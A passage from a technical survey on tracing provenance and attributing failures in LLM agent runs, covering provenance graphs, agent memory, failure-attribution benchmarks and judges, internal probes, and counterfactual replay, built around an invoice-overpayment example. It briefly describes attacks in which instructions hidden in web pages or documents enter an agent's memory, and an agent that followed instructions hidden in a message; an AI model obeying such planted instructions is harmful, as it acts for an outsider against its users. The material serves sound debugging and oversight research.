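| A model that compares the texts afterwards | Two texts agree but have separate origins | Sources that a summary changed beyond recognition |
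| The agent itself, for example in a citation | The agent cites something it didn't use | Sources the agent used but didn't mention |

The harness is the best source of links between records. It inserts each output into the prompt template, so it can store the output's identifier at that moment, along with the position in the prompt where the text went. An ordinary span can hold this in an extra field. Code that runs between calls makes linking harder. In a harness where the root model writes a program, outputs pass through variables, loops and joins before reaching a model again, and each step has to carry the identifiers along.

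#### Matching after the fact

If nobody stored the links, a program can search each prompt for earlier outputs. In the invoice run, a 500-token summary that appears word for word in call 3's prompt is almost certainly the output of call 2. Finding the word "match" is much weaker evidence, since that word could appear in any prompt about invoices. And if twenty sub-agents each report "no issues found", the text doesn't show which report a later call read.

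Wong and Chen tackled the related problem of deciding which process on a computer resulted from which command in an agent's log. Their matcher searches a limited time window for processes that fit the command, and makes a link only if it finds exactly one. It marks the link as inferred and not as proof of cause. If it finds two or more candidates, it makes no link. Wong and Chen reason that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown, since one agent may be blamed for another's action.

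This rule is sensible, but it fails in a case that Wong and Chen demonstrate. When the evidence for the true process is missing, a similar process can be the only candidate left, and the matcher links to it with no sign of ambiguity. Their portable collector, which slowed three test workloads by medians of 62% to 409%, takes samples at intervals and can miss whatever happens between them. Matching text in an incomplete trace can fail the same way, because the only matching output in the log may not be the only one there was.

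#### Watching the files

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose software labels each link between a step and a file. The label is "observed" if a tool named the file it worked on. When a command runs a script, the software compares the working folder before and after, then labels the changes "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused them. A link based only on the model's own statement stays "declared" permanently. The software also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents, which identifies the version.

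Comparing files before and after a script runs shows which files it wrote, but not which files it only read, because their contents don't change. A backward trace therefore needs another method to find the script's inputs. Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that makes the product. Their published comparison with two rival platforms didn't test these links, so there is no error rate for the labels.

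#### Asking a model

A model can compare two texts and judge whether one derives from the other, which helps find paraphrases that a text search misses. But agreement between two texts doesn't show that one came from the other. If a supplier's email and the contract both mention delivery in 30 days, a model may link a summary to whichever it reads first. Each judgement also needs its own span so that someone can check it.

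Little is known about how often any of these methods gets a link wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the whole chain from sources to final output, though they don't claim to have covered everything and no second person checked their ratings. Until such a benchmark exists, an investigator should at least report the weakest link in a trace, because a single inferred link among harness records makes the whole trace inferred.

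### What influenced the decision and what supports it

The main contribution of the survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues is a set of nine relations with a separate test for each. Four of them are enough for the invoice case:

| Relation | Test | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the harness supply this text to this step? | Call 3 used the summary |
| Derive | Is one text a transformation of the other? | The summary derives from the contract |
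| Depend-on | Would the step have behaved differently without it? | Unknown for call 4 and "match" |
| Support | Does one text, taken as given, justify the other? | The contract doesn't support paying 48,000 euros |

Only an experiment or a method that tracks the flow of information through the run can show whether one text depended on another, because dependence is a matter of influence. Support is a matter of content, so a third person can judge it by reading the two texts, without knowing anything about the run, provided that everyone has agreed beforehand how strong the justification has to be.

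The information that influenced a decision may differ from the information that shows whether it was right. The word "match" may have made the root model more likely to pay, although the documents didn't justify paying. Page 31 of the contract contradicts the payment, but the root model never read it. An accountant who asks whether the payment was right needs only the contract, not the trace. The contract alone can't show a developer which part of the system to fix, because it was correct all along.

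Reports on agents often confuse these relations. When a product lists the "sources" of an answer, it usually shows the documents that the harness supplied (Use), but readers take them as Support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this a common over-claim in the evaluation of citations. In their worked example, a log that keeps only the support relations loses thirteen of the twenty links, including the one showing that a tool call's arguments depended on a particular value. Such a log also cannot distinguish two runs that reached the same claims from the same evidence by different calls.

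The harness can log influence directly in one situation, when the code makes a step conditional on an earlier result. If the payment tool runs only when call 3 returns "match", the payment couldn't have happened without that word, and no experiment is needed. The survey calls this relation Trigger, which covers whether a step happened at all, whereas Depend-on covers how it went. In the invoice case, a model comes between the verdict and the payment, so the code alone doesn't show whether the verdict influenced the payment.

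### A list of candidates

The central weakness of a backward trace is that most of its links are Use links. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a step that receives all ten passages from a search. The step has ten links because the harness supplied ten passages, even if the model took its answer from only one. Following all ten links back gives ten candidate causes with no ranking.

The number of candidates grows quickly in common designs. In one continuing conversation, the twentieth call uses the outputs of the nineteen before it, so tracing back from it returns the entire run. In the printing workflow, each decision uses the previous one, so the lineage of the choice at layer 500 includes 499 earlier choices. The harness by Lumer and colleagues ran one sub-agent per entry and gave the root model their combined printout. For the document with 1,772 entries, that means 1,772 candidates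 unless the harness tracks which part of the printout came from which sub-agent. In the invoice example, all four calls were on the route, so tracing back ruled out none of them.

Traces are more selective when each call reads less. If the root model in the invoice case had read the contract, the summary, the fields and the verdict, the payment would have linked directly to all of them. Its context held only the fields and "match", so an investigator can be certain that anything the contract contributed came through call 3. The root model's short context is a poor record of the run, but it makes the graph more informative, as long as the harness logged the rest of the run.

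More detailed logging doesn't solve the problem. A log that recorded the position of every token in every prompt would still only show what the harness delivered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues advise developers with a limited budget to log at the level of steps and spend the money on being able to re-run a step with an input changed and on a procedure for people to judge support. They argue that no amount of logging produces either of the missing relations. That seems right to me, although step-level logs need to include the list of inputs to each step, which many current logs lack.

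The list of candidates can also be incomplete. A model may answer from its training while an unrelated document sits in its context, and the trace then leads to the document. PROV-AGENT's graph includes an entity for the model behind each response, so an investigator can treat the model's training as another possible source. But every response has this link, so it doesn't indicate when training affected the answer.

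### When the trace leads into an earlier run

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that later runs can read. Suppose the invoice agent saved its summary of the contract in March to avoid rereading 30,000 tokens. In April another invoice arrives from the same supplier, and the agent reads the note instead of the contract. The April trace doesn't contain the contract, so tracing back from the payment ends at the note, which looks like an outside source.

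To continue, the search needs a link from the note to the call in the March run that wrote it, and a link from that call to the contract. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend storing these details with the note when the agent writes it: the type of source, the time, the author, the evidence, the kind of transformation, the confidence and the history of changes. An investigator can't recover most of them later from the note's text. "This contract has no price cap" could be a quotation, a model's inference from a summary or a claim the supplier made in an email.

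Where a note came from also matters for security. The survey describes attacks in which instructions hidden in web pages or documents enter an agent's memory, stay there unnoticed and influence its actions in a later session. A trace of only the later session would show the agent acting on its own notes, without showing that the instructions came from outside.

Memory also makes versions more important. If the agent rewrites the note in May, somebody who opens the store in June sees text that the April run never read. The store should keep the old version, marked as replaced, and the April trace should refer to it. The contract that the note describes can also change. Brueckner and colleagues' software compares fingerprints and flags a notebook entry if the file it cites has changed since the entry was written. The same check on the invoice agent's note would show that it describes an old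 contract.

After finding the bad note, the investigator needs to find the other payments that relied on it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, has a "blast-radius" query that follows links forward from a faulty input or model version to find all the runs it affected. Another query restores the state of the graph at a past date. Each link's label shows whether the software recorded it at run time or derived it later. A forward search returns candidates for the same reason a backward one does, so the investigator has to review the payments it finds, and some will be fine.

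Agents often merge notes, which multiplies the candidates across runs. A single note on "this supplier's usual terms" could be condensed from forty earlier runs, each with its own inputs. The logs of those runs must also still exist at the time of the search. If the company deletes traces after 30 days, a search in June ends at the March note, however carefully the harness linked it.

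## Finding the faulty call by reading the trace

The backward trace from the 48,000-euro payment returned all four calls, so somebody still has to work out which of them went wrong, usually by reading the trace. Researchers call this task failure attribution. It means using the log of a failed run to identify the agent that caused the failure and the step at which it happened. A step is normally one turn by one agent, so each call in the invoice run is a step. People take a long time to read such logs, so most research gives the log to a model, called the "judge", and compares its answer with a human-written label.

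### Two definitions of the faulty step

The two main definitions sound alike but can lead to different steps. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, take a failed run *τ* and imagine correcting the action at step *t*, with all earlier steps unchanged. If the corrected run succeeds, step *t* is a "decisive error". A run can contain several, and the label goes to the earliest:

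min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ* with step *t* corrected) = 0 }

This definition picks the earliest fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the run's point of no return, which is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

min { *t* : *Z*(steps 1 to *t*, then any continuation) = 1 }

The difference is easier to see with two more details in the invoice case. Call 3 has instructions to return "unclear" if the contract summary states no price, and a person then looks at the invoice. The root model always pays when it reads "match".

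| Call | Would correcting it have prevented the overpayment? | Could the run still have gone well afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (invoice fields) | It contained no mistake | Yes |
| 2 (contract summary) | Yes | Yes, if call 3 had returned "unclear" |
| 3 (the check) | Yes | No |
| 4 (root model) | Yes | No |

The earliest fix is call 2, the summariser, and the point of no return is call 3, the check. Which one a developer goes by determines whether they rewrite the summariser's prompt or repair the check. Chen and colleagues deliberately choose the check. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They blame the verifier because the run was recoverable until then.

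Neither formula works if taken literally. A model's output varies, so the root model might have refused to pay even after reading "match", and strictly speaking the run was lost only when the money left the account. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whose job it was to catch the error. The earliest fix has a different problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". But if every later step becomes correct, fixing the very first mistake always rescues the run, even if that mistake was harmless. Other researchers who use the definition let the run continue on its own after the correction. That is more sensible, but nobody can tell from reading the trace how the run would have continued.

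### Who&When and its three methods

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 have at most 10 steps and come from teams of agents assembled for each question by an algorithm, CaptainAgent. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Answering the questions requires web searches, files and several stages of work.

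Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent and one step at fault, gave a reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. All three discussed the unsure cases until everyone agreed, without taking majority votes, and then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log.

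The paper tests three ways of using a judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.

- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time, decides each time whether the newest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.

- Halving: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then reads only that half, and so on until one step is left.

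The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In half of the tests, it was also given the correct answer to the question that the agents had got wrong. Each percentage below is an average over the tests with and without that answer, and in the first two columns both kinds of log count equally.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, CaptainAgent logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
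|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The best step-level result, 14.2%, is less than three percentage points above a random guess. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, but it was worse than guessing at naming the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to a judge needing the whole conversation to compare agents but losing track of single steps in a long text. Naming the agent is also easier because a run has few agents and many steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading Magentic-One logs all at once, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong action.

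In 2025 tests, all three methods' accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. But when Zhang, Yin and colleagues added up the verdicts over all Magentic-One logs, every method found that the web-browsing agent was most often at fault, as the experts had. A developer with fifty failed runs may therefore learn which agent is most often at fault, even from a judge that is unreliable on any single run.

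### What happens when the judge sees the inputs

Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of these logs, developers couldn't reliably find the faulty step from the log alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes each call's full input, the system's design and the agents' configuration. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent. Annotators working independently agreed moderately well on the faulty step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and better on the faulty agent, at 0.72.

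The best method that only reads the trace lets the judge open parts of it as needed, as a person would. Chen and colleagues ran it on the full record, then took parts of the record away:

| What the judge could open | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system description or configuration | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Seeing the inputs helps the judge most in identifying the faulty step. When the log omitted the prompts, its accuracy on the step fell from 30% to 19%. The 76% improvement that Chen and colleagues describe is relative, for a rise from 17% to 30%. Even with the complete record and the correct answer to the task, the judge got the step wrong in seven out of ten runs. Without the answer, it was right 26% of the time. Re-running the agent from suspicious steps raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

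### Two methods that model the run's structure

A plain judge reads a log as one long text. EMFA, the system in Liao, Zhai and colleagues' *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), first turns the log into something like the provenance graph of the previous section. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer. Who&When logs don't store links between steps, so a model works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. EMFA follows these links back from the failure, then goes forward again while a model marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on, and where it was corrected. It searches separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search produces at most two candidates, and a model then judges which repair would have made the run succeed.

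Using GPT-4o and without being given the correct answers, EMFA identified the right step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent logs in Who&When and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. CHIEF, the best earlier method, scored 45.6% and 29.3%. The 3.5-point lead on Magentic-One amounts to two of 58 logs. With three open-weight models in place of GPT-4o, EMFA never beat CHIEF's published figures.

The ablations (tests with a component removed) are more informative than EMFA's lead. Without the error-tracing search, EMFA found only 1.7% of the faulty steps in the Magentic-One logs. Without the search for loops, it still found 31.0% in those logs, but its score on the CaptainAgent logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Tracing how an error spreads evidently matters. The final stage's contribution is harder to judge because Liao and colleagues kept it in every variant. That stage follows written rules for assigning blame,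 for example when one agent makes a bad plan and another executes it. These rules may help simply because they match the annotators' habits.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with fewer than 10 million parameters instead of prompting a large one. The model converts each step to a list of numbers, then updates that list with information from the steps before and after, using separate weights for each direction. The earlier steps help show whether a step was reasonable, and the later ones show its effects. The model then combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent and feeds this back into the steps, so that the same sentence can count as an error from a checker but not from a planner. It gives each step and each agent a probability of being at fault.

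Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon on 3,208 failed runs from the TracerTraj collection and tested it on 790 others. It found the faulty step in 63.3% of them (66.2% according to the paper's ablation results). The best rival found 52.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model that read the whole log, found 32.7%. Without further training, ASCon found 20.1% on Who&When, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3%. One likely reason ASCon lost its large advantage is that an automated process made the TracerTraj labels, partly by inserting faults into runs, and a trained model can learn what inserted faults look like.

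ASCon still helped another model on Who&When. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received ASCon's probabilities along with the log, it found the right step in 43.5% of cases, nearly twice as many as either model alone. Presumably the probabilities narrowed the search even when ASCon's first choice was wrong.

### What goes on inside a judge

General models have improved at this task as well. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When with plain prompts. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the CaptainAgent logs and 25% to 39% of the Magentic-One logs. The CaptainAgent scores are all multiples of 1/63 and the Magentic-One scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the tests probably covered 63 and 28 logs, about half of the benchmark. If so, the scores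 can't safely be ranked against EMFA's, and the 14-point gap between the best and worst of the five models on Magentic-One logs comes from four logs.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a judge that gives the wrong step still has the right one somewhere in its internal computation. They studied seven small open-weight models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), whose internals can be inspected. While a model read a log, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the labelled step from the others using only those numbers, and took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

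The probes identified the faulty step more often than the best of three prompting methods in all 14 combinations of model and log type. For Qwen 7B on the CaptainAgent logs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time and prompting 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers.

To use it, they looked for two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the first group put most of their attention weight on the labelled step, and those in the second have the largest direct effect on the answer. Their method, "grafting", takes a vote among the first group and adds the winning step to the output of the second. Labels are needed to find the heads, but not to apply the method to a new log. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's score on the CaptainAgent logs to 30.2%. On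 the Magentic-One logs, the score rose only from 7.1% to 10.7%, compared with 28.6% for the probe.

The probe and the prompted judge are hard to compare fairly because only the probe was trained on the experts' labels. It may have learned where annotators tend to put the label as well as what an error looks like. Zheng and colleagues compare their probes with prompting and grafting, but not with a rule that uses only a step's position. Their models are also far smaller than the ones an investigator would use as a judge.

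### How far a judge can get without reading

On some test sets, the faulty step is usually the last one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs of agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, was right on 67%, 88% and 96% of the runs in three of their sets. None of the judges or trained methods they tried did as well on these sets.

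The reason is that most of these agents had done nothing harmful. They gave up near the end, and the labels put the fault there. Naagarajan and Streif checked this by replaying each run. After every change the agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the correct result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) included a change that made success impossible. The other 530 had no such change, so their labels are a convention. In the 66 runs that did, always naming the last step was hardly better than chance.

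Mistral-Small-24B, acting as a judge, at first named the labelled step in 41% of runs on one set and 5% on another. After being told the convention that an agent's giving up counts as the faulty step, it named the labelled step in 85% and 31%. Many of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition of the faulty step.

Position helps less on Who&When, where always naming the first step is right for 16% of the CaptainAgent logs. Even so, one published method scored only 15% when Naagarajan and Streif ran it with its official code. Other methods clearly do use the content of the logs, since the best published result in their comparison is about three times the rule's score. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that researchers report how far a method beats the best position-based rule, which seems a reasonable minimum.

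### What reading alone can't settle

Early errors can be harder to find than late ones. In the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, the judge found the faulty step in 8% of cases where it was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Yet most of that system's faulty steps come early, during planning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look fine until something built on it breaks, whereas a late error tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. The other two systems showed no such trend, so it may depend on how long a system keeps exploring before anything goes visibly wrong.

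People also disagree about which step is at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three specialists to mark every faulty step in 289 logs independently, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. The disagreements often reflect different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, an annotator who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who is happy for them to start by writing code. Many runs also contain more than one mistake, including 81% of those in TRAIL, another collection of annotated traces. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, accepts several answers for some of its runs, according to *DeFA* (2026).

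In, Kim and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came mostly from requiring a single answer. When they sampled a model several times, the spread of its answers matched the spread of the experts' answers well. This is partly convincing, but a method is also more likely to be right when several answers count as correct, and an investigator who wanted one faulty step gets a list of candidates. Their proposal to rank the steps is useful because a developer can check those that all three experts marked before those that only one did. Ambiguity is also a smaller problem in some runs than in others. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because methods already get nearly all of them right.

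A more basic problem is that a judge can only produce a plausible explanation, because both definitions of the faulty step are about runs that never happened. *Who Broke the System?* acknowledges that its 2026 judge approximates the test by reasoning over the log. The last stage of EMFA uses the same approximation. A judge that read the invoice trace would very likely blame call 2, because the missing clause is the most obvious gap and the rest follows from it. But the root model may have ignored the verdict, in which case the log would look the same and repairing the summary would change nothing. Accuracy scores can't expose this mistake, because the annotators read the same log and may have found the same explanation convincing. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to run call 4 again with a different verdict.

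Finally, an agent can make the right decision through a faulty process. Suppose the next invoice from the supplier is for 38,000 euros. The summary again omits the cap, the check again returns "match", and the agent pays the correct amount. *Z* is 0, so neither definition finds a faulty step, although the process has the same flaws as before. Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so scores on them don't measure performance on such cases.

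Outside a benchmark, nobody may know which runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B whether each of their runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Their own detector, which compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs, did considerably better. But if 5% of runs fail and the detector wrongly flags one successful run in ten, only a quarter of its alerts are real failures. If 1% of runs fail, only 6% of its alerts are real. An accountant who wants to catch the faulty summary before it costs money would do better to take a few paid invoices and compare each contract with its summary, which doesn't require judging whether the run failed.

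## Testing a call's influence by changing it and running again

The invoice trace doesn't show whether the root model would have paid the 48,000 euros regardless of what the contract summary contained. An investigator can find out with counterfactual replay, which means re-running the agent from a recorded point with one thing changed, in this case the summary.

### One replay, step by step

Suppose the investigator suspects call 2, the contract summary. The test has four steps:

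1. Restore the agent to the moment when call 2 returned its output. This includes the instructions, the invoice fields, the model versions and settings, and any files or databases that later calls can reach.

2. Replace the output. The new summary is the old one plus a sentence that states the 40,000-euro cap.

3. Let the run continue. The harness makes calls 3 and 4 afresh, and nobody edits anything else. The payment tool is a dummy, so no money leaves the account.

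4. Repeat, because a model's output varies from run to run.

In 20 such runs (the numbers are invented), the agent pays the 48,000 euros once. That figure means little until the investigator also runs a placebo replay, which follows the same steps but puts the original summary back in. With the original summary, the agent pays in 18 of 20 runs. The effect of the missing clause is the difference:

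18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, or 85 percentage points.

With 20 runs on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 93 points, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain.

The placebo also guards against two mistakes. First, the agent didn't pay in two of the 20 placebo runs, although nothing had changed, so a single run with the new summary and no payment could have been due to chance. Second, if the run had been restored incorrectly, for instance without part of the root model's instructions, the placebo runs would probably have behaved differently from the original run.

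In this agent, the summary can reach the root model only through call 3, so the result also shows that the root model responds to the verdict. In an agent with several routes between two calls, each route needs its own test.

The choice of replacement determines which question the test answers. Liu and Li describe methods that delete an event, replace it or neutralise it, and these can give different results. If the investigator deleted the summary, call 3 would probably return "unclear" and the agent wouldn't pay. That would show that the agent needs a summary, but not that the cap affected the decision.

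At the invented prices used earlier, calls 3 and 4 together cost about $0.026, so the 40 replays cost about a dollar, or 23 times as much as the original run. That is cheap for one suspect call, but for an agent with a thousand calls, the investigator has to choose which ones to test. The backward trace and the judge's guesses help with that choice.

### ReplayRCA, a benchmark with a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to score models that diagnose failed runs. A model reads the whole trace, is told that the run failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. The score, which they call causal repair, is

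(successes after the change) / 5 − (successes in the placebo) / 5,

where the placebo repeats the agent's own action at the same step. A high score means that the change turned failures into successes. (The invoice test subtracts the other way round because it counts bad payments.)

The tasks are set in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where an agent looks up orders, issues refunds, adjusts stock and emails customers. Ordinary code, rather than a model, compares the final state with the correct one, and refunds must match to the cent. Before every intervention, the software reruns the recorded actions and confirms that each tool gives the same reply as in the recording.

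Canale and Soulis kept only failures that would rarely become successes by chance when rerun. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts, and at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action could succeed. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the order means little. In five of the 62 failures, no model's correction ever worked.

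In one condition, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step in each run, without any diagnosis. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The effect relative to the placebo was −0.6 points, close to the zero expected when the action is unchanged. A study without a placebo would have counted more than a quarter of these replays as repairs.

The chance of recovery also depends on where the replay starts. The same failures recovered only 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action. Part of the gap may come from the selection, since Canale and Soulis chose these runs for doing badly in exactly that test. But one of their examples shows the effect of the starting point within a single run. An agent had refunded a customer for late deliveries in 44 steps, and its compensation email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed different corrections:

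| Correction | Models | Successes after it | Successes in the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Looking up one particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Looking up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A different refund amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The placebo did better from step 42 than from step 43, probably because a replay from step 43 sends the faulty email again, while one from step 42 lets the agent write a new one. A placebo is therefore a fair comparison only if it starts at the same step as the change. The score can also be negative, as in the last row, where the new refund amount was wrong and ruined runs that would otherwise often have succeeded. With five replays on each side, the results for any one failure are rough. Even five successes against none would be compatible with a true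 effect of about 40 points.

Replay gives different results from labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step does very well on some labelled collections. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They also measured how often each model chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, at 87%, but eighth on causal repair.

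A model that is good at diagnosing failures after a run may not be good at supervising a run in progress. In a second test, a model watched each run live, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this test than when it diagnosed the same failures afterward. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

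The scores come from one simulated company, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The diagnoses are also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. They state that a correction can work at a step where the error did not begin. If an agent skips the policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can rescue the run and earn full credit. Replay therefore doesn't help decide which definition of the faulty step to use.

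### Drawing the same step again

Whoever writes a replacement step brings in their own idea of the mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by having the same model take the step again from the same context. If the outcome changes often, it was sensitive to that step. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on.

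Redrawing a call also reruns every step after it, which complicates the test. Suppose the summariser in the invoice case mentions the cap half the time when rerun. Redrawing call 2 then lowers the payment rate to about 48%, because runs that omit the cap pay 90% of the time and runs that mention it pay 5% of the time. Redrawing call 1 has the same effect if call 2 runs again after it, even though call 1 made no mistake. Redrawing any step before the important one therefore has a large effect.

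Shah picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Redrawing call 3 while the summary lacks the cap leaves the payment rate at about 90%. Over 20 runs, that is too close to the original outcome to count as a clear change, so the point of commitment is call 2.

Redrawing a call's output can reveal an accidental mistake, but not one the call makes every time. If the summariser's prompt asks only about delivery dates, every summary will omit the cap. Redrawing call 2 then changes nothing, so the call looks harmless even though it caused the overpayment. To find such a fault, an investigator needs a forced replacement, such as the corrected summary. Running both tests is safer because if correcting a call's output changes the agent's decision but redrawing it does not, the fault is probably in the call's prompt or inputs.

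Shah validated the method only on small artificial models of a run, in which he had decided beforehand which steps caused the failure. In one, the method correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the method split the responsibility almost equally between them. These tests show that the calculation is right, but not how well it works on a real agent, whose contexts are long and whose steps depend on each other in unknown ways. The report on a customer-support agent that followed instructions hidden in a message only demonstrates the method.

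### Trying several corrections for each step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) goes through a failed run and asks a model for up to three small corrections to each step. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. If several work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words. Across 3,000 maths, programming and web-search problems, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

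The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Bonagiri and colleagues clearly ran the changed version and tested the result only for the programming problems, which account for 201 of the 555 repairs. For the two sets of web-search questions, a model judged whether the changed run had reached the right answer, and the paper is inconsistent about which method they used for maths. The paper's totals also don't add up, since it lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 problems.

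The test also lacks a control, such as re-running the step without changing the call. Suppose that a re-run succeeds by luck one time in ten. Three attempts at one step then produce at least one success 27% of the time, and three attempts at each of ten steps do so 96% of the time. Taking the best of several attempts can therefore blame a step because a re-run happened to succeed, and this becomes more likely as the run gets longer. The problem is smaller where the later steps are deterministic, as when a program only has to run its tests again.

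Finally, the prompt that asks for corrections contains the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of the corrections fell by 21 points on one set of web questions and 6 on the other, but rose by 6 points on programming. Some corrections on the web questions therefore probably worked because they brought in the answer, so their success is weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. A manual check of 60 repairs on these questions confirmed 45 of the 51 that had a clear verdict. This supports the model's judgement of the final answers, but not the attribution of failures to particular steps.

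### Deleting one document at a time

In *Bridge Evidence*, the largest experiment of this kind, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested how documents influence an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times and reading up to ten passages per search. For each passage the agent had read, they deleted that passage and re-ran the agent from that point. They did this for 1,000 questions, which gave 23,322 observations after they removed runs with a single turn. They scored each passage by combining the changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

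They then compared this score with the usual measure of a document's value, which is how much it helps a model that reads only the question and that document. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the passages scored as influential in the run but didn't help on their own.

In one example, an agent had to find which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. Its first search returned a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The agent needed her name for its next search, which found the party. An investigator who looked only for the document containing the answer would miss the first passage.

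Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 36% overlap isn't a separate finding, because two unrelated measures would produce almost the same figure when 3.3% of passages helped a reader and 36.9% scored as influential. They repeated the comparison with search-engine scores in place of the reader and again found a correlation near zero.

Some of the 36.9% may be noise, and their design has no placebo replay to show how much. They made the model choose its most likely token every time, which removes most but not all of the variation between runs. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages up, which can change a model's wording even when the passage was irrelevant. On average, the deletions made the answers and the next searches slightly better, and the typical deletion changed nothing. Re-runs with nothing deleted, or with an irrelevant passage of the same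 length substituted, would have measured the noise. The agent also ran on a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that the scores describe that agent reading those documents, not the documents themselves.

### What breaks the test

To replay a run, the investigator must be able to restore an earlier state and change only one thing, which several ordinary features of agents make difficult.

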